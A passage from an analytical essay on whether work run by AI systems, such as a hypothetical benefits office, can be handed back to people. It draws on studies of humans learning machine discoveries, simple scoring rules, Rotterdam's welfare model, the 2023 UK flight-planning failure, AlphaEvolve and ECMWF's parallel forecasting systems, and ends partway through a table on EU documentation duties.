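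Delavari and colleagues then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The training took about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs, in which the learner tried to pick the male eye and immediately saw the right answer. Before training, both groups scored close to chance, at 51.6% for the ophthalmologists and 52.0% for the others. Afterwards they scored 65.9% and 66.2%.

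Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex. Beginners performed as well as professionals once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to them, although the job was thought to take long experience. The hard part may be finding out what to look for. If so, an office that has lost its experienced staff could still teach new staff any part of the system's practice that someone has put into words.

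Feedback seems to have mattered too. The ophthalmologists scored 74% and the others 80% during practice, when they saw the answer after each pair. Both groups dropped to about 66% in the final test, when they saw no answers.

The trained observers did nearly as well as the network that inspired their lesson. The network scored 0.73, meaning it had a 73% chance of ranking a random male eye as more male than a random female one. This is roughly comparable with the observers' task. But the network was weak because Delavari and colleagues had few photographs to train it on. In earlier research, a network trained on about 1.8 million images reached 0.97, so the observers gained only about a third of that network's advantage over guessing.

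They also may not have learned the network's method. The five differences are real features of eyes, but Delavari and colleagues did not show that the network relied on them. This might not matter much for the benefits office if what the officers learned worked when tested on old files.

The research group has since used similar techniques to study a more medically useful question, whether an eye disease caused by diabetes looks different in men and women (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*).

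### Passing a strategy on without the machine

A benefits office would have to train one group of officers, who would then have to train their successors, possibly long after the AI system had gone. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can pass on a machine's discoveries in this way, with 1,155 participants recruited online.

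The participants moved through a network of positions joined by links, and each link changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. They had ten moves and could see only the links leading from their current position. The obvious strategy, taking the largest reward available at each move, earned at most 2,000 points. The best strategy earned up to 2,650 by accepting three early losses of 50 to reach the links worth 400. Every network was new to the participant, so memorising a route didn't help.

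Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. From the second generation on, every player was human. Each chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing only each candidate's score. They then watched and repeated that player's moves before trying the same networks themselves.

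Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, 90% of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of these 15 populations, three generations after people last learned directly from a machine.

Participants did more than copy blindly, since they applied the strategy to new networks. In each generation, about 30% to 50% also described it in writing, although later players never saw these descriptions. People can evidently keep a machine's discovery going by demonstration, even if only some of them can explain it. Craft knowledge survives the same way, and the strategy seems just as fragile, since six of the 15 populations lost it. However, the groups were small, and the players could not pass on written instructions,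 as an office could in a manual.

The strategy can also be stated in one sentence, something like "take the early losses to reach the big rewards". Brinkmann and colleagues had chosen the task so that people would rarely discover the strategy but could learn it. In their pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too complex to learn and pass on. The researchers propose that a machine's discovery lasts among people only if it is hard enough to need a machine, easy enough to teach, and visibly better than what people already do.

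In a computer simulation, researchers varied how hard a machine's discoveries were for people to make and how learners chose their teachers. Very hard discoveries survived when learners copied the best performer, but not when they copied somebody at random. A benefits office would therefore need a way to tell which officers were good at the new method.

### What a benefits office lacks

The learners in these studies had several advantages that claims officers might not have.

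| Setting | Clear score? | Quick feedback? | Machine available to learners? | Expert learners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | Yes | Yes, from the solutions | Only its saved lines of play | Yes |
| Professional Go | Yes | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes |
| Retinal photographs | Yes | Yes, during practice | No, only lessons drawn from it | Some, but it made no difference |
| Network game | Yes | Yes | Only recorded moves, and only for the first human learners | No |
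| Benefit claims | Only in part | Rarely | Only while the system still runs | Fewer every year |

All four studies had a clear score and quick feedback, the two things the office lacks most. A Go player knows within hours whether he has won. An officer who wrongly refuses a claim may find out months later through an appeal, or never if the applicant gives up. An officer who wrongly approves a claim will probably never find out, because applicants do not appeal approvals.

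During an orderly withdrawal, the office could train officers on old claims, using the AI system's decisions as the answer key. Officers would decide each claim and immediately see whether the system had agreed, much as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's solutions. But AlphaZero had proved its strength by winning games under undisputed rules. The benefits system has met its targets for speed, cost and appeals, which is not quite the same as deciding claims correctly. Officers trained to agree with it would learn its mistakes too, and would have no separate score to check their decisions against.

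Lack of expertise may be less of a problem. The retinal study and the network game suggest that beginners can learn a machine's discovery if it is simple and somebody shows it to them. The chess concepts were much subtler, and Schut and colleagues chose players at the limit of human knowledge because they suspected that nobody else could learn them. If an office had only new recruits, they could probably learn the parts of the practice that can be explained in a sentence, but I expect they would struggle with the rest.

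### Rules that are too long to work out by hand

Learning a method is not enough if using it takes too long. Suppose that engineers recover the benefits system's entire rule and it turns out to be fairly simple. It uses 40 yes-or-no facts about each claim, such as whether the doctor's letter is less than three months old. Every fact that is true changes the claim's score, and so does every pair of facts that are true together:

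score = Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, aᵢ is the amount that fact adds to or subtracts from the score when true, and bᵢⱼ is the further change when facts i and j are both true. The second sum counts each pair once. The office pays the claim if the score reaches a fixed level. Forty facts make 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs, so the whole rule has 820 numbers and would fit on a few sheets of paper.

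An officer could understand this rule in five minutes, but applying it by hand would be slow and error-prone. If 20 of the facts are true, she has to look up 20 single values and 190 pair values, then add all 210. At five seconds each, that takes about 17 minutes. Thirty claims would take her nearly nine hours, not counting the time to read the files. If she makes one slip in every 500 steps, about a third of her totals will be wrong.

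Other rules would strain her memory or require her to consider too many claims at once. If the system also compares each claim with every other claim in a queue of 300, there are 44,850 pairs to consider, and each new arrival adds 300 more. AlphaZero's practice is partly like this, because the grandmasters could learn to recognise a promising plan but could not search as many continuations as the program does before choosing one.

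A spreadsheet solves the officer's problem with the 40-fact rule. She ticks the boxes that apply and the spreadsheet shows the total, which a colleague can check by hand if an applicant disputes it. Premise 4 is therefore much weaker if people may use ordinary software. For an office with computers, a practice that nobody can learn is a serious obstacle, but one that people can learn and only need software to carry out is not.

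The retinal research has a similar example. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier study in which the same group measured known features of young adults' retinas, such as the angles of the vessels and the shape of the optic disc, and combined them in a standard statistical formula to judge sex. The formula scored 0.78 on the same measure as the networks. The comparison is loose because the photographs were different, but the formula seems to have done better than both the trained observers working by eye and the small network that had inspired the observers' training. The researchers could also see from the formula which features differed between the sexes.

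Handing work back to people does not mean taking away their tools, so an office that uses a spreadsheet has not just replaced one machine with another. Running a copy of the AI system's weights on the office's own computer would not count, because staff could not answer for its decisions if nobody could say what most of the numbers were for. Every number in the 40-fact rule has a stated meaning. If the legislature makes one fact irrelevant, staff know which 40 numbers to remove, although they may have to adjust some of the others afterwards.

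Staff would still have to find reasons for the numbers. At ten minutes per pair, one person could review all 780 in 130 hours, or roughly a month. She might find that a gap in someone's work history counts for less when there is a hospital letter, presumably because the letter explains the gap. She might also find a pair that lowers the score for no reason anyone could defend at a tribunal. The office could then delete that pair and count how many old decisions would change.

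Reviewers' time limits this approach more than computing power does. If the rule also used every group of three facts, it would have 9,880 more numbers, and one person working at the same speed would need about a year to review them. Adding every group of four would mean another 91,390 numbers and about nine more years of review. An ordinary computer could still work out the score almost instantly, but the officers would be issuing decisions that nobody had yet found reasons for.

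## Whether handing back requires the AI's practice at all

Premise 5, that only the AI's practice would work, is false for any function people can perform well enough in an older or simpler way. MacKenzie and Spinardi lacked the evidence to settle a similar question about crude bombs. The question is easier to settle for office decisions, because researchers can apply a simple method and a complex one to the same past cases and count each method's mistakes.

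### Rules that fit on a card

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for bail in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant without bail until trial. In the jurisdiction they studied, the legal question was whether the defendant would return to court. They had records of 165,000 nonviolent cases from 2010 to 2015, with 64 facts about each.

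Their complex method was a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. It had 1,000 trees and could use every fact except race. The simple method used only the defendant's age and the number of court dates he had missed. Jung and colleagues estimated how much each raised the chance of missing another date, scaled the results so that the largest was 10, and rounded them to whole numbers.

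| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

A 24-year-old who has missed one court date scores 12, and a 40-year-old who has missed two scores 10. If judges released everyone who scored below 10.5, they would release 84% of defendants instead of 69%, so only about half as many would face bail. Jung and colleagues estimated that the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The two-fact rule did almost exactly as well as the random forest, and both did better than nearly all of the 23 judges who had handled at least 1,000 cases, partly because the judges were inconsistent. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%, although they saw similar people.

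These are estimates, because when a judge set bail, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. Jung and colleagues predicted this with a statistical model, which could be wrong if judges noticed something in court that the records left out. To check how much that would matter, they assumed that a hidden trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of not appearing. The estimates typically moved by half a percentage point. They moved by about one point when the researchers assumed a tripling instead, so the result looks fairly robust.

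For the benefits office, the comparison with the judges may matter more than the comparison with the random forest. It suggests that a fallback procedure can be better than the practice people followed before they had the AI system. Officers who take the work back could use a rule more accurate than the old manual, even if they never learn how the AI system decides.

Jung and colleagues repeated the exercise on 22 public datasets, with tasks such as telling malignant cells from benign ones. This time they limited the rules to five facts, each worth a whole number of points between −3 and 3. Given one case of each kind, the rules ranked the pair correctly 87% of the time on average. A random forest that used all the facts, an average of 38 per dataset, did so 92% of the time. An ordinary statistical model with all the facts did no better than the short rules, and neither did a more elaborate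 way of choosing the points, with up to six hours of computing time per rule.

They also offer a mathematical reason why simplifying does so little damage. They treat the simple score as the full score plus random noise, and show that

A_simple = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A_full) / √(1 + γ))

A is the share of pairs that a score ranks correctly, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full score among cases of the same kind. If the full score ranks 92% of pairs correctly, the simple score ranks about 87% correctly when γ is 0.5 and about 84% when γ is 1. The drop is small because most pairs are far enough apart that a moderate error does not reverse their order.

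The formula assumes that the errors are random and average out to zero. But a short rule for disability claims might leave out a fact that matters only to people with a rare illness. Nearly all its errors would then fall on those people, though the average would still look good.

The choice of datasets also limits what the 22 results can show about premise 5. Jung and colleagues included only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the facts given. They excluded tasks such as recognising images from their pixels, where a machine is most likely to use something people cannot. In the research on retinal photographs, for instance, the formula based on measured features scored well below the best network, though the two were tested on different photographs. A random forest that works from a table of facts is also easier to match than an AI system that can read the hospital's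 letters.

The two decisions also differ legally. Bail depends on a forecast, which a score is a natural way to make, whereas a disability allowance depends on whether the applicant meets certain conditions. A tribunal would not accept refusing a claim because the applicant resembles people who usually don't meet them. The office could more easily defend using a score to decide which claims to pay at once and which an officer has to read.

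### The cost in the benefits office

Going back to an older method brings two kinds of loss, which invented numbers for the benefits office help to separate. Suppose the office once had 200 officers who each decided ten claims a day, or 2,000 in total. The AI system decides all 10,000 claims that now arrive each day. The officers got 8% of their decisions wrong, and the system gets 3% wrong.

| Who decides, and how | Decisions a day | Growth in backlog a day | Errors per 2,000 decisions |
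|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system, by its own practice | 10,000 | 0 | 60 |
| A machine that follows the old manual | 10,000 | 0 | 160 |
| 200 officers with the old manual | 2,000 | 8,000 | 160 |
| 200 officers who have learned the AI's practice but are no faster | 2,000 | 8,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 officers with the old manual | 10,000 | 0 | 160 |

If the office switches the system off and brings back 200 trained officers with the old manual, the backlog grows by 8,000 claims a day. After a year of 250 working days, 2 million people are waiting. Even if no more claims arrived, the officers would need another 1,000 working days, or four years, to catch up.

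This backlog comes from the volume of claims and would be just as large if the AI had only ever followed the old manual. Teaching officers the AI's practice would shorten it only if the practice made them faster. The failure is still serious. Chin and colleagues include this kind of overload among the ways people lose control, because a system that handles small problems well one at a time can be overwhelmed when too many arrive at once.

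The harm from lacking the AI's practice is the extra errors. Officers using the old manual make 100 more wrong decisions in every 2,000, or 25,000 more a year at their pace. Being wrongly refused an allowance may be worse for someone than a delay, so it would be a mistake to treat the extra errors as minor just because the backlog is bigger.

People who rebuild a lapsed program usually hope to do the work as well as their predecessors did, and by that standard an 8% error rate is a success. Applicants used to 3% may disagree, and a tribunal could reasonably ask why the office gave up a more accurate method.

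A scoring rule might reduce both costs, but it would save the officers less time than one might hope. An officer who decides ten claims in an eight-hour day spends 48 minutes on each. To decide 10,000 claims a day, 200 officers would have to average 9.6 minutes per claim. If a fifth of the claims still needed the full 48 minutes, those 2,000 claims would take up all the officers' time, leaving none for the other 8,000.

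Ordinary software would therefore have to apply the rule to the simpler claims without an officer opening the file. The staff could answer for the rule if they had written it, knew the reason for every point and checked a sample of the results. That would probably count as handing the work back. If a court had ordered a person to decide every claim, however, this arrangement would not comply, and the office would need about 1,000 officers whatever method they used.

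### When everything around the work has changed

The calculation depends on the old manual still fitting the job. It may no longer fit, because an office that runs on an AI system for years will tend to change its forms, rules and dealings with other organisations to suit the system.

Suppose the manual's first step is to establish when the applicant's illness started. The AI system could infer this well enough from wage records, so the office dropped the question from its form to save applicants trouble. Officers who go back to the manual now have to write to each applicant and wait for a reply. A new form would fix this for future claims, but not for those already in the queue. The officers haven't forgotten anything, and knowing the AI's practice might help them only if they could also infer the date from the wage records.

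The volume of work can also be an adaptation to the AI system. Because each AI decision cost almost nothing, the office may have begun to review every recipient monthly instead of yearly. If 7,500 of the 10,000 daily claims are monthly reviews, returning to yearly reviews would cut those to 625 a day. The total would fall to 3,125 a day, which 313 officers could handle. Much of the backlog would disappear because it consisted of extra reviews that nobody had thought necessary before the AI.

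Other adaptations are harder to reverse. The office can change its own form, but it needs the legislature to simplify a benefit with 600 rates and other agencies to stop relying on a decision within the hour. Lapsed programs face changes like these too, but an AI-run function may be worse off in one respect. When people stop an activity altogether, others learn to do without it, whereas an AI-run function stays in daily use until the handover, and others will have come to rely on its speed.

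### How Rotterdam replaced a model

Rotterdam has taken part of a welfare function back from a machine-learning model. Every year the city checks whether some of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients are still entitled to their payments. From 2017 it used a model, developed with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose whom to check. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, found that the model calculated a risk score between 0 and 1 from 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments. The city invited the people with the highest scores to an interview, unless there was a reason not to, such as a recent check.

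The city suspended the model in 2021 after a critical external review of its ethics, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. The model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, gives February 2022 as the model's last month of use and states that the model did not process age. Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* had obtained the model and its training data, so their list of inputs is probably more reliable. They found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

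Rotterdam tried to develop a better version but gave up because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills would act as a substitute for nationality or origin. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Heronderzoek*, a leaflet for recipients, gives two reasons why somebody may be invited: the city picks some people at random each year, and it carries out checks on particular subjects.

A random draw is about as simple as a fallback procedure can be. Nobody at the city had to work out how 315 inputs combined, or learn to combine them, so premise 5 was false for this function. A random draw probably finds fewer incorrect payments per interview than an accurate risk score would. But the city had changed its standard and now cared more about avoiding discrimination than about the number of errors found per interview. By that standard, the model's practice was not worth recovering.

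Rotterdam was an easy case in other ways. The model only suggested whom to interview. City staff had always done the interviews and decided whether each payment was lawful, and the city had been using other selection methods alongside the model. The city also chooses how many people to check each year, so it could not build up a backlog like the benefits office's. An office that had let a model make the decisions would have had much more to rebuild.

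### Six hours of manual flight planning

When flight-plan software used by United Kingdom air traffic control failed in 2023, volume was the whole difficulty in handing its work back to people. Before an aircraft enters British airspace, controllers need the part of its flight plan that concerns them, in a format their system can read. NATS, the company that runs the service, did this mostly by hand in the late 1990s and had largely automated it by 2004. The software was not an AI system and followed rules that people had specified, so any difficulty people had in taking over its work cannot have come from a practice devised by an AI.

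On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included the code DVL, which can mean Devil's Lake in North Dakota or Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It shut down to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down as well, all within about 20 seconds.

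Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), this cut capacity from about 800 plans an hour in a typical busy period to about 60. People at the Swanwick control centre knew how to do the work because they regularly corrected the few plans the software rejected. But the centre had only seven terminals for it, and staff at the other centre, Prestwick, had not learned to enter complete plans.

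The controllers' system held four hours of processed data, which gave them some time. That data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route, so the staff concentrated on updating flights already in the air. From 11:00 the authorities limited departures into British airspace to 360 an hour. They cut the limit to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00, with exceptions for some flights. The automatic system returned at 14:32, six hours after it had stopped, and the last restrictions ended shortly after 18:00.

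The fallback procedure kept flights safe but fell far short of normal service. NATS reported no safety incidents, and about three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people and cost between £75 million and £100 million. It ended because engineers repaired the software with the manufacturer's help. The manual work was too slow for people to have taken the function back permanently.

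NATS estimated that processing 80% of the normal load by hand would require about 200 more staff in the seven busiest months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It also expected them to make more mistakes, which would create a safety risk. The independent review panel accepted that hiring them was not justified, but asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving during a failure. The failure under review cost about as much as employing the extra staff for seven to nine years, so cost alone is not an overwhelming argument against hiring them, although they would have prevented only part of the loss. NATS would also have had to employ them, which gave it a reason to put the estimate high.

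Flight planning resembles the example of the 200 officers with the old manual. The practice was familiar and trained people were at work that morning, but the function still shrank to less than a tenth of its normal size. If an AI system had devised its own method for reading flight plans, the queue at the seven terminals would not have been any longer.

### Markets that people can no longer read

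In Rotterdam and at NATS, people could ignore how the machine had worked. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper by the economist Brunnermeier (2026) for that August's central banking symposium at Jackson Hole, describes a scenario in which people could not ignore it. AI systems largely determine prices in this scenario, and human traders need to make sense of those prices, even though they do not need to trade as the AI systems do.

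He calls the problem *asymmetric understanding*. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one side knows facts the other doesn't, but both would describe the situation in the same terms. In asymmetric understanding, one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. An AI system that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may anticipate what traders will do, while the traders have no categories that capture what the system is doing.

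Brunnermeier defines understanding a thing well enough for a particular question as knowing enough that further correct detail would not change the answer, so people need not know how everything works inside. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and scientists explained its mechanism only in 1971. Doctors could use it safely before then because its effects were stable, and the explanation did not change how they prescribed it. An AI trader is different because it adapts to the people studying it, so a pattern they found last year may no longer hold.

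This matters for a human fallback because traders steady a market by buying when others are selling in a panic. Brunnermeier argues that they will be reluctant to buy if they cannot tell why the price fell. He also considers a "kill switch" for AI trading partly an illusion. Trading programs supply most of the market's liquidity (the ready supply of buyers and sellers), so an abrupt shutdown would remove that liquidity and leave other firms' hedges half finished. Human traders could not replace it, just as cash could not make up for a complete shutdown of electronic payments.

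He proposes dividing markets into a slow venue for simple orders and a fast one where AI systems dominate. If AI trading went wrong, regulators could switch it off and let essential business move to the slow venue. That venue would also give human traders the regular practice they need to keep their skill. In normal times, however, a divided market has fewer buyers and sellers in each venue and spreads risk less well.

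The proposal deals with unreadable prices better than with volume. A slow venue that normally handles a tenth of the trade might be overwhelmed if even half of the rest arrived in one afternoon. Brunnermeier limits the transfer to essential activity, much as NATS gave priority to certain flights, but somebody would have to decide quickly which trades were essential. Traders on the slow venue would probably also watch prices on the fast one, which would bring back some of the confusion the division was meant to prevent.

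Brunnermeier presents all this as a speculative worst case and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh its dangers. His evidence on dependence comes from older technologies. Satellite navigation has made paper maps harder to buy and people worse at finding their way without it. As people stop paying in cash, the network of cash machines, depots and deliveries shrinks, and nobody could rebuild it quickly after a cyberattack. When a blackout stopped card payments in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, only cash still worked.

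People once read maps and paid in cash everywhere, so these examples concern lapsed skills and neglected equipment. They don't directly support the idea that practices devised by an AI are especially hard to replace. The blackout even supports the fallback objection, because people could use notes and coins without anyone processing card payments by hand. Only Brunnermeier's claim about prices goes beyond an ordinary lapse, and he has a theory for it but no measurements yet.

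The benefits office could face a form of asymmetric understanding if applicants began using their own AI systems to write their claims. These systems might learn what the old manual rewards and produce letters that no experienced officer would doubt. Brunnermeier recommends blunt, strict rules against such opponents because each fine distinction gives them something to exploit, though he admits that blunt rules treat good and bad risks alike. A short scoring rule would be hard to exploit if it relied on facts the office could check itself, such as age or a hospital's own records. If it gave points for what applicants wrote about themselves, it might be easier to exploit than the manual.

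### Two questions about any function

In these cases, the difficulty of handing work back depends mostly on whether people ever did the work and whether they can do it at today's scale. Both questions can be answered without knowing how the AI does it.

| | People can do it at today's scale | People cannot do it at today's scale |
|---|---|---|
| **People have done it before** | Choosing welfare recipients to check in Rotterdam | Processing flight plans in the United Kingdom; deciding 10,000 claims a day with 200 officers |
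| **People have never done it** | Sending every applicant a weekly estimate of the waiting time (invented) | Comparing each new claim with all the others in the queue before deciding it (invented) |

If people have done the work before and can still handle the volume, they can take it back using an old method or a simple new one. They may need some retraining, but at worst this is like restarting any program that has lapsed. If the volume is too great, the office needs more staff, ordinary software or less work. Adopting the AI's practice would make decisions more accurate but wouldn't shorten the queue much.

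People may find a task easy even if they have never done it. No officer ever sent applicants a weekly estimate of the waiting time, because it would have taken too long by hand, but a clerk with a spreadsheet could start next week. She would not need to know how the AI system had made its estimates, only whether hers were accurate enough to be useful.

Premise 5 is most plausible for work that people have never done and could not do at the present scale. There may then be no older method to revive and no simple rule that approximates the AI's practice. Even so, the office can ask whether it needs the work done. For example, comparing each claim with all the others might catch a few organised frauds that officers would miss, but the office could decide to stop the comparison and accept those losses. It could not stop if the legislature had since made each person's payment depend on everyone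 else's claim.

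## Ways to keep an AI-run function within people's reach

The argument that AI-run work is unusually hard to hand back is strongest when the AI system's way of doing the work exists only inside the system. An organisation can often prevent this, but it has to start while the system is running well and nobody yet wants the work back.

### Having the AI write the rules

Instead of making each decision itself, an AI system can write a program that does the work. If the AI later becomes unavailable, people still have the program. For example, Google's data centres use a rule that came from AlphaEvolve, a system developed by Google DeepMind. People give AlphaEvolve a starting program and an automatic way to score results. Language models propose changes to the program, and the system scores each new version and builds on the promising ones.

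The rule helps Google's scheduling software, Borg, decide which machine should run each new computing job. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept more jobs, even if its processors are idle. The technical paper *AlphaEvolve* calls such idle capacity "stranded". AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using, tried out new versions in a simulator based on records of past workloads, and found this one:

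score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take up, and m is the corresponding share of its free memory. Among the machines that can run the job, Borg favours the one with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
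| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
| C | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

B ranks last because the job would use half of B's free memory but only a tenth of its free processors, which might leave some processors without enough memory to be used. The terms m/c and c/m penalize this imbalance, since their sum is smallest when the two shares are equal. C ranks above A because the job would take up a smaller share of C.

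Google tested the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then introduced it in all its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

Google had considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to schedule jobs by trial and error. It preferred AlphaEvolve because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The technical paper does not give the difference in performance, and Google was judging its own product, but readability does not seem to have reduced performance in this case. Elsewhere it can reduce accuracy somewhat, as it did when Jung and colleagues limited their rules to five facts.

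If an AI system's whole practice is in code like this, premises 2 and 3 are false, because a record exists and nobody has to extract anything from the weights. Premise 4 is much weaker, since ordinary software can apply the rule without the AI.

Readable code can still leave out the reasons that Naur thought a new team would need. The scheduling code uses the name "cpu_residual" for c, although a residual is normally what remains and c is what the job would use. The code also doesn't show why C should beat A. Another common method does the opposite, filling the fullest suitable machine first to keep emptier ones free for large jobs. AlphaEvolve's choice presumably suits Google's workloads, but engineers with only the formula would not know when to change it. With the simulator as well, they could test both methods to find out, so the simulator is worth keeping with the code.

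A benefits office would find this approach harder to use because it has no automatic way to score whether a decision was right, and because much of its work is reading letters, which no short program can do well. However, the AI system could read the letters and fill in facts such as the date an illness began, and a readable rule could then decide the claim. The system's way of reading would remain in its weights, but officers already know how to read a hospital letter. If they lost the system, they would work more slowly but would not have to learn an unfamiliar method.

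Specifying the problem also takes work. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that its researchers set up most of their mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months adjusting their problem statements and scoring before AlphaEvolve gave them valid solutions. That effort is useful if people later want the work back, because the experts learn which constraints matter.

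Competition may tempt companies to use the code without understanding it first. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a computer's fast temporary storage, when similar work had previously taken people months. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one of its circuit designs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the company's next generation of chips. Engineers may still understand a surprising design, but a company that waited for them to work out every reason behind it would lose much of the time it had saved. If the code is readable, they can at least work out the reasons later, even if the AI is no longer available.

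### Keeping an understood method running

If no readable rule is good enough, an organisation can let the AI system work in its own way and keep using another method alongside it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this with its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which calculates the weather from the laws of physics, and its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which was trained on past weather data. ECMWF put AIFS into operation alongside IFS in February 2025 and reported that it outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20% (ECMWF, 2025). That July, it added a version of AIFS that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025).

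ECMWF still runs both systems and upgraded them together on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The new AIFS forecasts waves and snow cover better than the new IFS, but ECMWF also improved how IFS handles heavy rain and sea ice. *Model cycle updates* (Sleigh, 2026) lists further versions of IFS, including one linked to the centre's next supercomputer.

This arrangement weakens premise 5, because a method that people understand already produces forecasts every day. Nobody calculates the forecast by hand, but ECMWF's scientists can explain IFS and change it. Since both systems forecast the same weather, the scientists can also measure how much accuracy they would lose without AIFS.

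ECMWF has a practical reason to keep IFS. A forecast has to start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The 51-forecast version of AIFS takes this estimate from IFS, according to ECMWF, and would have nothing to start from if IFS were switched off today. Learned weather models also mostly train on ECMWF's physics-based reconstructions of past weather, as *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains. AIFS may eventually stop needing a starting estimate from IFS. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes research at ECMWF into forecasting directly from observations. If that research succeeds, ECMWF may have to justify the cost of IFS mainly as a backup.

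The cost of running both methods could be hard to defend, because AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy that the physics-based model needs to make a forecast. Governments fund ECMWF, but a private company that paid for both could lose business to a rival that paid only for the cheaper one.

The method people understand does not have to handle all the work, though. In the benefits office with 10,000 claims a day, 20 officers could decide a random 200, ten each, without seeing the AI system's answers. They would notice immediately if the office dropped a question from its form that the manual relied on. If each officer could train four recruits a year, there would be 100 officers after one year, 500 after two and more than enough after three. That is slow, but much better than having no one left to teach. A company that kept a similar group would be paying 20 salaries that its rivals were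 not, so it might do this only if a regulator required them all to do the same.

An older example from Google shows how an understood method can fall behind if nobody improves it. In 2016 DeepMind and Google developed an AI system that recommended ways to save energy when cooling data centres, which operators carried out by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a successor that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible changes would affect energy use, and sent instructions to the data centre, where a local system checked them against its own safety limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time and return the cooling to the site's ordinary rules.

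When direct control began, the energy needed for a given amount of cooling was 12% below its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% below. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said, "Rules don’t get better over time, but AI does." Going back to the historical level would have raised energy use by about 14% at first and about 43% nine months later, even though the old rules had not become any worse.

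People can improve the ordinary rules by adding what the AI has found. Operators said they had learned from the recommendation system to spread the cooling load across more equipment instead of less. The later system surprised them by using winter weather to produce colder water than usual. Both ideas fit in a sentence, so engineers could have tried adding them to the rules and narrowed the gap. Gamble and Gao do not say whether Google did this.

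The operators learned about spreading the load while carrying out the system's recommendations by hand. Google then automated that step because it took the operators too much effort. An organisation could keep some of that opportunity to learn by having staff carry out the recommendations by hand at one site, or for one day a month.

### Requiring records

The law could also require organisations to keep records. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess benefit claims, to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must cover, including the system's "general logic", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, its accuracy and its test results. Amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties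 to December 2027 for uses such as benefit claims, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the documentation to show that the system complies with the Act and to give authorities what they need to check this. People who had to take over the work would need different information, such as how to decide an unusual claim.

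Financial firms in the EU already have a duty closer to handing work back. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer services that these firms buy from suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a documented and "sufficiently tested" plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service. The contract must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running.

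| What a successor team needs | AI Act documentation | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| How the system decides | Its general logic | Not required |
| Why it decides that way | Reasons for the developer's design choices | Not required |
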